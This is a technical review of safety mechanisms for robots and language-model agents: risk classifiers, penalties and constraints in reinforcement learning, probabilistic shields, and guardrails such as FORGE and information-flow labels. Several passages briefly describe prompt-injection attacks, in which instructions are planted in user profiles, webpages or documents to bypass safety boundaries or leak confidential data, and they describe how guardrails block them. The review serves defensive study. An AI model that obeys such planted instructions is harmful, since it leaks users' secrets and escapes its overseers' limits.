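Some earlier and competing systems choose among similar actions without assigning a penalty to every kind of error. The oldest, *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023), shows why danger needs its own condition. It gave a language model the same command 15 times, with different examples and a different order of objects, and measured how much the answers varied. If they varied little, the command counted as clear. Otherwise the model had to answer whether the robot could do the task, and the command counted as ambiguous if the answer was "yes" and infeasible if it was "no". The best version sorted 71% of commands correctly. CLARA has no unsafe category, so if the model responded to "microwave the metal bowl" with the same plan every time, the command would count as clear.

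*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which uses fixed rules instead of assigning a penalty to each error. A language model lists a command's possible hazards, their severity, whether the robot could prevent them, and any missing facts. SafeGate rejects the command if the robot can't prevent a severe hazard. It defers to a person if a critical fact is missing or if its library has no safeguards for the hazard. Otherwise it authorises the command and monitors the safeguards while the robot works. Its questions can therefore be about danger itself, for example when a user wants a bottle taken to someone in the bedroom and the bottle's contents are unknown.

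In a test of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones, but it deferred on only 28.3% of the ambiguous ones. When GPT-4o, the model SafeGate used, chose among the three responses without the rules, it deferred on 91.3% of ambiguous commands but authorised only 51.8% of safe ones. Obi and colleagues argue that SafeGate resolved some ambiguous commands through reasoning, though they acknowledge that its deferrals need more work. A rule that reliably blocks hazards may still do little to detect ambiguity. The rules also depend on the language model's list of hazards, so a hazard the model overlooks can pass.

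Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, let operators trade questions against autonomy but kept refusals out of that trade. Their small model checks each tool call by a software agent and gives probabilities for executing, asking and refusing. It refuses if refusal is the most likely of the three. If not, it calculates

p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

and executes if the result reaches a threshold that the operator sets. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of questions without removing any refusals.

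With a threshold of 0.68, Safety Sentry refused 92.7% of the actions it should have refused. It asked a needless question for 5.1% of the actions it should have executed, and it executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. On an email service absent from its training data, it refused 93.5% of the actions it should have refused, but it confused executing and asking more often, with needless questions rising to 16.5% and missed questions to 7.7%.

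Chen and colleagues also trained the model to use information about what a user permits. If a user has approved routine changes in advance, the model can make them without asking. But it should not take a forbidden action because someone planted instructions in the user's profile to bypass a safety boundary. When a profile changed the right answer, the model chose correctly 87.0% of the time.

However, Safety Sentry ignores the probability of refusal whenever another response is more likely. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to executing, 0.05 to asking and 0.45 to refusing. Because refusing is not the most likely response, Safety Sentry compares only executing and asking. The probability of executing becomes 0.50/0.55, or 0.91, so the agent executes. With the same probabilities for clear, ambiguous and unsafe, CATWAY would ask. A designer could fix this in Safety Sentry by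 also blocking execution whenever the probability of refusal exceeds a small limit.

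## Penalties and constraints in reinforcement learning

Derner's penalties guide one decision at a time, and an operator sets them by hand. A robot can also learn from penalties over many attempts. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in a real or simulated environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training gradually adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward.

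### A price or a limit

A designer who wants a robot to heat soup without starting fires can include danger in the training in two ways. One is to subtract a weighted cost from the reward:

reward − λ × cost

The cost measures harm, for example one unit per fire, and the weight λ sets how much each unit subtracts from the reward. As with Derner's penalties, the reward for making enough soup can outweigh the penalty for a fire.

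The other way keeps reward and cost apart. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent's task is to

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer chooses. The reward can then measure whether the robot did what the user meant, while the cost measures hazards. The model also allows several costs, each with its own limit, which makes it a form of divided budget. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, prefer limits to prices because a price needs tuning and doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within any particular limit.

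### When a penalty is too small

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for building legal and other rules into software agents, uses a small example to argue that finite penalties can't generally replace hard constraints. An agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one. The risky action earns G with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it breaks a rule, and the agent pays a penalty M. The expected reward for taking the risk is

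(1 − ε)G − εM

The penalty therefore deters the agent only if M is greater than (1 − ε)G/ε. If G is 1 and ε is 0.001, M must exceed 999. The table shows how the agent behaves at other levels of risk when G is 1, both with a penalty of 500 and with a constraint that limits the chance of a violation to 1%.

| Chance of a violation | Penalty must exceed | With a penalty of 500 | With a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
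| 10% | 9 | Never takes the risk | Takes it 10% of the time |
| 1% | 99 | Never takes the risk | Always takes it |
| 0.1% | 999 | Always takes it | Always takes it |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | Always takes it | Always takes it |

Besanson fixes the penalty first and then picks a risk small enough to make the violation worthwhile. Such a risk always exists, so no single penalty deters violations at every level of risk. But if the designer knows the risk before setting the penalty, a large enough penalty always works. Knowing only that the risk is at least 0.1% is also enough, because any penalty above 999 deters violations at that risk and all larger ones.

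The example therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Besanson's formal claim that in some settings no finite penalty can guarantee compliance. In any one version of the example, a penalty above the threshold makes the agent choose the safe action, just as a ban would. The formal claim would hold in an environment with infinitely many risks, some of them arbitrarily small. For a single risky action, a designer can calculate the penalty needed if the risk is known, but not if it is unknown or may change.

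Changes in the payoff cause the same problem. A penalty of 1,000 deters risks above about 0.1% when success is worth 1. If the value of success rises to 10, the agent accepts risks of up to about 1%. A constraint with a limit of zero rules out the risky action whatever the payoff, which is the advantage Besanson stresses.

However, a limit of zero is practical only if the agent has an action with no risk, as it does in the example. A kitchen robot with that limit could never start the microwave, since even a ceramic bowl carries a small risk. Once the limit is above zero, a constraint can be more permissive than a penalty. In the table's second row, a penalty of 500 stops the agent from taking a 1% risk, while a 1% limit lets it take that risk every time. In the first row, the constrained agent randomly takes the 10% risk one time in ten, which keeps its average risk at 1%.

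Neither penalties nor constraints help if the agent has never seen the harm. If an action causes a violation 0.1% of the time, an agent that takes it 1,000 times in training has a 37% chance of seeing no violation. The agent then estimates the risk as zero, so no penalty deters it, and even a limit of zero violations appears to be met.

### A price the agent learns

Penalties and constraints are closer than they look, because the most common way to enforce a constraint is to learn a penalty. In the Lagrangian method, the agent trains on reward − λ × cost, and the program regularly adjusts the price:

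λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The step size η controls how fast the penalty λ changes. Suppose the limit is 25 and η is 0.01. If the agent's average cost is 40, λ rises by 0.15, and if it is 20, λ falls by 0.05. When the process settles, the resulting policy is also optimal for an agent with a fixed penalty of the same size, at least under the theory's assumptions.

With a fixed penalty, though, the designer chooses how heavily to penalize harm and then sees how much harm results. In the Lagrangian method, the designer sets a limit on harm, and training adjusts the penalty to meet it. If the designer doubles the reward for heating soup, a fixed penalty counts half as much relative to that reward, but the Lagrangian method raises the penalty until harm is back within the limit.

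The penalty weight rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the agent has to cause harm to learn. This is one reason engineers train agents in simulation. The weight also tends to lag behind the agent's behaviour, a problem that *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) calls "dual lag". It keeps rising until the agent is back within the limit, and by then it may be higher than necessary. The agent then becomes overcautious, the weight slowly falls, and the agent exceeds the limit again.

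A faulty hazard detector causes a problem that is harder to notice. If it misses half of all violations, an agent that uses its whole budget of 25 will have a true cost of about 50. The penalty will not rise, because the measured cost is still within the budget.

Belouadah and colleagues note that a finite penalty can match a constraint exactly without being learned in this way, if it has the right mathematical form and the problem meets certain conditions. Smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess cost, typically match the constraint exactly only as the penalty grows without bound. Large penalties also make training noisier and can make the agent too cautious, so a designer can't simply choose a huge one.

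### A limit is also a budget

Researchers commonly call a policy safe if it stays within a budget, meaning an average cost below 25 units per episode (one complete attempt at a task). If each collision adds one unit, a robot that averages 24 collisions per episode counts as safe.

Average cost can hide a rare disaster. An agent that incurs no cost in 49 episodes and a cost of 1,200 in the fiftieth averages 24, so it counts as safe. A cost function that adds up different harms also pools them into one budget.

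The limit can be much stricter. If the cost is 1 when a task ends in a fire and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a fire, and a limit of 0.001 allows one fire in 1,000 tasks on average. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe limits on the average cost of the worst cases. In the example above, the worst 2% of episodes have an average cost of 1,200, which would far exceed a limit of 25. Designers can also require safety at every step, which they often enforce with a separate component that blocks individual actions.

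Discounting can also weaken a limit. The standard theory discounts later costs, often by 1% per step, so a fire 500 steps into an episode counts for less than 1% of a fire at the start. A designer who cares equally about both fires has to check the undiscounted total, as recent benchmarks do.

### Oscillation around the limit

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used set of simulated tasks for testing these methods. Robots move towards targets, push boxes or run as fast as they can, and they incur costs for hitting obstacles, entering hazard zones or exceeding a speed limit. The goals are fixed, so the tasks measure how well agents avoid hazards but not how they handle ambiguous instructions.

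The team compared 16 algorithms on 54 tasks with a cost limit of 25. One algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, adds a learned penalty for costs to PPO, a standard training method that ignores them. On the six speed-limit tasks for single robots, it reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with PPO. It did worse on navigation tasks, which vary more from one episode to the next. Its final cost exceeded the limit on 6 of 20 navigation tasks, reaching about two and a half times the limit in the worst case.

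During training, PPO-Lagrangian also swung further to both sides of the limit than CPO, a method that tries to keep each update within the constraint. Another version of the Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty weight based on the current violation and its rate of change, as well as accumulated violations. It spent less time far above the limit and earned similar rewards. Delay in adjusting the penalty weight therefore seems to explain much of the oscillation, and engineers can reduce that delay.

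### Fixed and learned prices compared

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and learned penalties more directly in *CRAX*, a newer benchmark. They trained eight algorithms on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and repeated every training run ten times. They again called a policy safe if its average cost was below 25. The table gives results for five of the algorithms. P3O raises its penalty when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, while FOCOPS limits both cost and how far each update can change the policy. The last column shows in how many of the 24 combinations of task and level each algorithm earned the highest reward among the safe ones.

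| Algorithm | Safe on level 1 | Safe on level 2 | Safe on level 3 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores cost | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 24 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 24 |
| P3O | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 24 |

The fixed penalty had a weight of 1 on every task, and it worked well only at the easiest level. When a simple robot had to reach targets among hazards, its average cost rose from 10 on level 1 to 50 on level 2 and 88 on level 3. The same weight was too high for a humanoid robot that had to obey a speed limit. The agent used only 1 of the 25 units of cost it was allowed and earned 9% less reward than PPO-Lagrangian. Tuning the weight separately for each task might have given much better results, but the Lagrangian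 method automates that tuning.

Counting safe tasks also does not show how large the failures were. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit on only one task, with an average cost of 25.3, and the worst result for FOCOPS was 32.5. The fixed penalty reached 418 on the hardest box-pushing task, nearly as high as the 461 for PPO, which ignores cost.

PPO-Lagrangian's good safety record came partly from doing very little. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk on only its two middle legs, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the safety limit but earned a reward of zero. The other algorithms that stayed within the limit did hardly any better, earning at most 0.1. On the hardest target-reaching task, PPO-Lagrangian earned 7, while P3O earned 56 and also stayed within the limit.

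Some of this lost reward is avoidable. When Tomilin and colleagues changed a general training setting that limits how much the policy can change in one update, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the easiest box-pushing task rose from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just under 25. This moved it ahead of FOCOPS, whose reward was 50. The rankings by reward therefore depend heavily on settings unrelated to safety.

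Final results are a poor measure of harm during training. On the easiest version of the humanoid speed task, the team tracked four algorithms that all finished within the limit, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O exceeded it by more than 25 units on average over the whole of training. Such violations matter little in a simulator but would rule out training the same way in someone's kitchen.

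Robots that rely on cameras face a harder problem. When agents had to learn from images instead of direct measurements, all the algorithms tested failed to learn a useful policy on the same five of the eight tasks, even at the easiest level. On the other three, they earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit.

### Returning to safety faster

Belouadah and colleagues tried to reduce the lag in the Lagrangian method. Their algorithm, CSPO, adds an extra penalty when the agent's cost exceeds the limit and removes it once the cost is back within the limit. The size of the extra penalty depends on how far the cost is above the limit and how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy. If a small policy change would reduce the cost sharply, CSPO makes a gentler correction to avoid overshooting.

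CSPO was compared with 11 other algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs per task and a cost limit of 25. Its average cost over the last 100 rounds of training was within the limit on all nine tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four, though on two of those by less than one unit. CSPO often earned more reward as well. With a one-legged hopping robot, it earned 1,692, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 607. On a running task, however, FOCOPS earned 43% more than CSPO and also stayed within the limit.

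CSPO's clearest advantage was speed of recovery. After breaking the limit, it took an average of 2 to 8 rounds to become safe again, depending on the task, compared with 5 to 26 for PPO-Lagrangian. But it didn't always break the limit less often. With a four-legged robot, there were about 123 violations for CSPO and 122 for PPO-Lagrangian, and on one navigation task CSPO had more.

The method also brings back a setting that the designer has to choose, the strength of the correction. Belouadah and colleagues made it stronger for running tasks than for navigation. They warn that CSPO needs good estimates of how policy changes affect cost, and that these estimates may be noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly. A kitchen fire is both rare and abrupt, so success at controlling a runner's speed is weak evidence that the method would prevent one.

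### When the environment changes

A constraint, like a calibrated error rate, holds only while conditions resemble those of training. If engineers freeze the policy, the penalty weight no longer adjusts when the robot meets a slippery floor or an unfamiliar kitchen. Agents that use nearly all of their budget are the most likely to exceed it when conditions change. A policy with an average cost of 24.9 will break a limit of 25 if its cost rises by even half a percent.

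*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the question of how well agents maintain safety constraints after a distribution shift "largely unexplored", because earlier studies mostly measured reward. The CRAX results don't answer this question, since the team trained new policies for each difficulty level.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tested trained agents in simulated environments with altered physics. Agents that couldn't adapt did poorly at balancing reward against safety violations. Agents that adapted to the new physics and checked their actions did better. Each result averages only three trained policies, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

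Continued learning may also help. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), agents trained in simulations with the wrong physics, then kept learning under the true physics. On all five tasks, the highest cost recorded during this second stage was within the limit. In a separate experiment on a real robot, the agent roughly doubled its initial reward without breaking the constraint. These results are encouraging for robots that keep learning after delivery, but they don't show that a frozen policy would remain safe.

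A designer who plans to freeze the policy can train it with a stricter limit to leave a margin. If the true limit is 25 and the agent trains with a limit of 15, its cost can rise by two-thirds before it exceeds the true limit. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian adapted reliably to limits of 15, 25 and 35, but that lowering the limit from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it to 35 gained. A margin protects only against harms that the cost function measures. If the simulator counts collisions but not sparks, even an agent trained with a limit of zero may put the metal bowl in the microwave.

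## Shields that block actions

An agent that learns from penalties or constraints usually has to cause some harm before it learns to avoid it. With a shield, engineers calculate the danger of each action in advance, and the shield blocks actions that are too risky. The agent doesn't need any experience of a hazard such as fire, but the engineers have to describe how the hazard arises.

### From a model to a blocked action

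The engineers first write a model of the environment, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of every outcome. They then state formally what must not happen, such as "the agent enters the lava". A computer calculates the risk of each action in each state:

risk of an action = sum of (probability of each next state × lowest achievable risk from that state)

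A shield assesses each action's risk by assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterward. Engineers choose a threshold, and the shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds it.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in a small grid world where an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava to reach a goal. In a simplified version, the agent is on a long slope, and every move has a 10% chance of sliding it one tile towards the lava instead of in the chosen direction. The risks are then:

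| Position | Moving sideways | Moving away | Allowed at 1% | Allowed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the lava | 20% | 11% | Neither | Neither |
| Second tile | 2.2% | 1.2% | Neither | Neither |
| Third tile | 0.25% | 0.14% | Both | Neither |
| Fourth tile | 0.03% | 0.02% | Both | Both |

A sideways move from the third tile, for example, has a 90% chance of staying at that distance and a 10% chance of ending on the second tile, so its risk is 0.9 × 0.14% + 0.1 × 1.2%, or about 0.25%. A threshold of 1% keeps an agent that walks sideways at least three tiles from the lava, and a threshold of 0.1% keeps it at least four tiles away. If the agent slides to the second tile, no action meets either threshold, so the shield allows only the least dangerous action, moving away.

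Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with a shield at each of the two thresholds and an agent without a shield, averaging the results over five runs of each. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably often, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### Masking, replacement and projection

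A shield can enforce its threshold in several ways. With masking, the agent chooses only from the allowed actions. With replacement, the agent chooses freely and the shield swaps a blocked action for a safe one, such as braking. With projection, the shield swaps a blocked action for the allowed action closest to it. If a robot arm is about to move at 2 metres per second and the safe limit is 1.2, projection slows it to 1.2. Projection is less useful for choosing bowls, because no bowl is obviously closest to the metal one.

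In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All three prevented every safety violation, while the unshielded algorithms still committed some after their training had settled. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left its optimisation problem without a solution, so it needed a backup controller.

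Subtracting a small penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened improved the results further. The size of this penalty matters less than in penalty-based training, because the shield still blocks the action if the penalty is too small.

### A threshold is still a budget

A 1% threshold permits some harm, so the shield has its own error budget. Misreadings of the user can't use up this budget, and a larger task reward can't increase it. The designer still has to decide what the 1% covers.

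The simplest shields apply the threshold to the risk from the current state onwards and ignore risks the agent has already taken. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accept this limitation to keep the calculation manageable. But small risks add up. On the third tile of the slope, each sideways move adds about 0.11 percentage points of risk compared with moving away. An agent that attempts 100 such moves has roughly a 10% chance of ending in the lava, even though every move passed the 1% threshold.

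The budget also depends on how many future steps the calculation includes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) varies this number while keeping the threshold at 5%. In the paper's crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. In its gravity task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and may crash into it.

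| Steps included | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |

A 75-step lookahead missed so much of the later danger that the shield allowed the risky road. Looking further ahead made the gravity task much safer but reduced the reward by two-thirds.

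Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the limit to the whole task. Their agent carries a "safety level" from state to state, which is the amount of risk it may still take. Before each action, it assigns a level to every possible next state so that

sum of (probability of each next state × its level) ≤ current level

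A state's risk level cannot be lower than the lowest risk achievable from that state. Suppose a kitchen robot has a risk level of 1%, and moving a hot pan leads to a clear counter 90% of the time and a crowded one 10% of the time. The robot could assign 0.5% to the clear counter and 5.5% to the crowded one, because 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the starting limit.

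If the robot can finish without risk at the clear counter, it could also assign 0% risk there and 10% to the crowded counter. By the α/p inequality, a 1% limit on the whole task allows a 10% risk in a situation that arises a tenth of the time. A threshold on each decision would block most of that risk but wouldn't limit the total, so a designer who cares about both has to set both limits.

### Comparison with learned constraints

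Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their shield with the constrained learning methods PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The tasks were managing a data buffer, crossing grids with bombs or lava, and playing a version of Pac-Man. The limit on the chance of reaching an unsafe state ranged from 0.1% to 5%, far stricter than the usual benchmark limit of 25 units of cost per episode.

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and testing on every task. It also reached or nearly reached the maximum reward on all four grid tasks. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward on every task. The shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one on most tasks, and much more slowly where it had to find a way around lava instead of walking straight across.

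The comparison favours the shield because the engineers gave it the exact probabilities that mattered for safety, while the other methods had to learn about danger from experience. The Pac-Man model had over 100,000 states even without the coins. A real kitchen would need a far larger model, and nobody would know all its probabilities.

### When the model is wrong

If the model underestimates a danger, the shield allows actions it should block. The robot may appear to work well, since it finishes its tasks and the shield rarely intervenes. The fault becomes visible only when accidents happen more often than the limit permits.

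Suppose engineers watch a robot carry a pan past a crowded counter 100 times, and the pan spills once. If they estimate the risk as 1%, a shield with a 2% threshold allows the move. But the 95% confidence range for that estimate means the true risk could be as high as 5.4%. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues calculate such a range for every uncertain probability and build the shield for the worst values within it (*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Their shield would block this move until the engineers had more data.

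They tested the method on variants of the data-buffer, bomb and Pac-Man tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small or moderate numbers of samples, agents using shields based on simple estimates often broke the safety limit, even while earning high rewards. Agents using worst-case shields stayed within the limit but earned less until there were more samples. With too little data, the team couldn't build a worst-case shield. A robot in that position would have to wait before starting work, rather than start with a hidden danger. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, so the evidence for very small limits comes mainly from the mathematical proof.

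This design has a second budget, for the chance that the true probabilities lie outside the calculated ranges. In the tests, that chance was 5%. Adding the 1% limit on violations gives a total of up to 6% by Boole's inequality, averaged over all the data sets the engineers might have collected. But if one set of ranges is wrong, every robot that uses it loses the guarantee at once.

Brorholt and colleagues instead update the shield while the agent learns. Their method starts with the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so almost every action looks too risky at first. Blocking them all would prevent the agent from learning which are safe, so 5% of the time it ignores the shield and picks an action at random. Some of these random actions may cause harm.

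In the gravity task, the final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, about 4% with the adaptive shield, and 4.5% with a shield that used the true probabilities. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, however, the adaptive shield's final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. Brorholt and colleagues explain that unfamiliar routes looked dangerous because the agent had little data on them, so the shield's caution kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route.

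### A hazard nobody specified

A shield accounts only for the dangers its designers have described. To keep the calculation small, they remove features from the model that seem irrelevant to safety. The coins in Pac-Man are irrelevant, but a kitchen shield that checks whether a container is metal and ignores whether its lid is sealed will assign no risk to microwaving a sealed glass jar, which may burst.

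Until the jar bursts, this failure looks the same as safe operation because the shield doesn't intervene. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because an estimated risk of zero passes every threshold. More data about metal bowls won't reveal the problem either.

None of these shields fully solves the problem. Galesloot and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the unsafe states, and Krasowski and colleagues limit their guarantee to models that cover every relevant aspect of safety. In some of their 2026 tests, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that each possible outcome has some minimum probability, but this helps only with outcomes that the model can represent. Designers also leave out some harms deliberately. For example, under the "legal" safety that Krasowski and colleagues describe, an unavoidable accident caused by someone else doesn't count as a violation.

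Designers can partly address this by writing down the model's assumptions and checking them while the system runs. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses a monitor that pauses the agent when an observation contradicts an assumption, so a failure that would have gone unnoticed can show up as a delay. But the monitor would detect the sealed jar only if the robot could sense lids and the designers had written an assumption about them.

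### When no safe action remains

Suppose a cart is moving at 1 metre per second towards a line 0.2 metres away. Its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second every second, so it needs at least 0.5 metres to stop. It will overshoot the line by at least 0.3 metres, but braking hard is still better than carrying on.

Projection gives no answer here because there is no allowed action to choose. Pranger and Könighofer's shield would select the least dangerous one from a table of risks, but no practical table could cover every movement of a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use neural networks instead. One predicts the worst harm that would follow an action if the robot then did its best to avoid harm. Another, the filter, adjusts the action to minimise

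(size of the change)² + λ × (predicted harm above the safe limit)

If a safe action exists and λ is large, the filter makes the smallest change that leads to one. If none exists, the same formula steers the robot towards the least harmful action. As before, λ is the weight on harm, but here harm is weighed against the size of the change, and the formula doesn't include the task reward. λ still has to be large enough. In a simulation of a system much like the cart, cutting the maximum λ to a quarter of its usual value reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%.

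Zhang and colleagues tested the simulated humanoid in 4,096 runs of each of two tasks. The robot had to stay out of marked regions, which could represent people. In the walking task, FAITH kept it out in 99.95% of runs and preserved 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. In the other task, the simulator pushed the robot at the start of each run. With FAITH, the robot stayed out of the regions in 85.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% without a filter and 84.5% with the best alternative. FAITH's lead over that alternative could be due to chance, and FAITH earned about 30% less reward. In runs where every method failed, the robot's average deepest intrusion was 40% smaller with FAITH than without a filter and 7% smaller than with the best alternative.

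After a strong push, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the protected region, which may look like a malfunction. Freezing while off balance could be worse, because the humanoid may fall on the person beside it. The team also demonstrated this fall on a real robot, with boxes in place of a person, but didn't collect safety statistics in those tests.

The filter has no formal guarantee, and its predictions depend on how harm is defined. Zhang and colleagues count only intrusion into a protected region as harm, so under their definition a fall isn't unsafe in itself. A robot that falls away from a person could therefore land on a dog that nobody had marked as protected.

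### When the task never finishes

If a kitchen shield rejects every bowl, the soup can't be heated. This failure is easier to notice than a hazard missing from the shield's specification, because the shield intervenes repeatedly while the user waits. At first it only delays or stops the task, but harm may follow if the task was preventing it.

In one of Georgescu and colleagues' tests, a mine pump must run when the water is high but stay off when methane is present, because pumping could cause an explosion. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules.

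The adaptive shield pauses the agent and revises the specification using a program that learns logical rules. It first weakens the assumption that turned out to be false. If no shield can meet the requirements under the new assumptions, it weakens a requirement too. In the mine, the revised rule requires pumping when the water is high only if there is no methane. A fixed shield that enforced both original rules met them in all training runs but failed in every test that included the conflict. The adaptive shield met the revised rules every time, with a similar reward, and overrode 19% of the agent's actions, compared with 40% for the fixed shield.

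Georgescu and colleagues also required that high water always clears eventually, because staying safe isn't enough if the mine remains flooded. No shield can ensure this if the methane never leaves. The software detected this problem, and the team had to add an assumption that the mine is sometimes free of methane for two steps in a row. The requirement still sets no deadline. The shield keeps it possible to clear the water but doesn't force the agent to do so.

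Their other test used Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The oxygen fell at a steady rate during training, but in testing it fell twice as fast once it reached a certain level.

| Method | Met the oxygen rule in tests | Test reward |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0% | 0 |
| Fixed shield with the old oxygen rate | 0% | 0 |
| Adaptive shield | 100% | 59 |
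| Fixed shield with the correct rate | 100% | 76 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100% | 22 |
| CPO | 100% | 20 |

The adaptive shield kept the oxygen rule and dropped only the requirements to reach depths that were no longer safe, so the submarine might leave a diver behind but wouldn't run out of air. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO were also safe, mainly because they had learned to do very little. Each method had only five training runs, so the gap between the adaptive shield and the shield that had the correct rate from the start could be due to chance.

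A perfect score after a repair means the agent followed the weakened rules. In the mine, the repair gave up some protection against flooding to avoid an explosion, which is probably the right choice. But allowing the pump to run in methane whenever the water was high would also have removed the conflict. The repair procedure searches for rules that don't conflict and doesn't measure how much harm each change might cause. A designer who uses it should specify in advance which rules it must never weaken.

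## Safety checks around language-model agents

The shields in the last section relied on a list of possible states and the probability of each outcome. Nobody can write such a list for a software agent that runs commands and reads email, or for a robot that follows a language model's plans in an unfamiliar kitchen. Many hazards also depend on context. *RoboSafe* (2025), which presents a safety check for household robots, gives the example of a microwave that is safe to turn on with food inside but dangerous with a metal fork inside. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about email. The command to send a message is harmless if the message draws only on a public document, but it can leak secrets if the agent has read both a confidential file and a document in which a stranger planted instructions.

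Designers put guardrails around language-model agents. These are checks that can warn about, revise or block an agent's actions. A guardrail may apply fixed rules or restrict how an agent uses information from certain sources. It may also use a second model to judge an action or forecast its consequences.

### Rules about an agent's history

A rule based only on the current command would treat the two emails the same. Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that could have influenced each one. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One rule blocks any action that sends sensitive data to an outside recipient and depends on untrusted input. FORGE traces dependence through any number of steps, so a summary of a summary of a confidential file still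 counts as sensitive. If one rule permits an action and another forbids it, FORGE blocks it.

For a given set of facts, the rules always produce the same verdict, however persuasive the planted instructions are. But the guarantee depends on the rules matching what the user wants and on the facts being true.

### Labels on information

Information-flow control attaches security labels to data and carries them over to whatever the agent derives from it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a version that labels data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read each document. A summary of a trusted and an untrusted document is labeled untrusted, and only people who may read both documents may read the summary.

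Two policies use these labels. One permits a consequential action only if the agent decided on it using trusted data. The other lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Together they can stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a webpage or file, even if nobody recognises the attack. Unlike Rahman and colleagues' calibrated limits for each type of argument, these policies have no permitted error rate.

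The labels record where information came from, not how much harm an action would do. They could stop a recipe website from choosing the metal bowl, but a user's order to microwave that bowl would pass because the user counts as a trusted source.

Labels also tend to spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label, making the labels useless. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier systems that completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo because of such restrictions. Designers can reduce the loss by giving sensitive tools only to certain agents in a larger system, according to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). More precise rules also help. Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE was about as secure as information-flow control on AgentDojo and substantially more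 useful.

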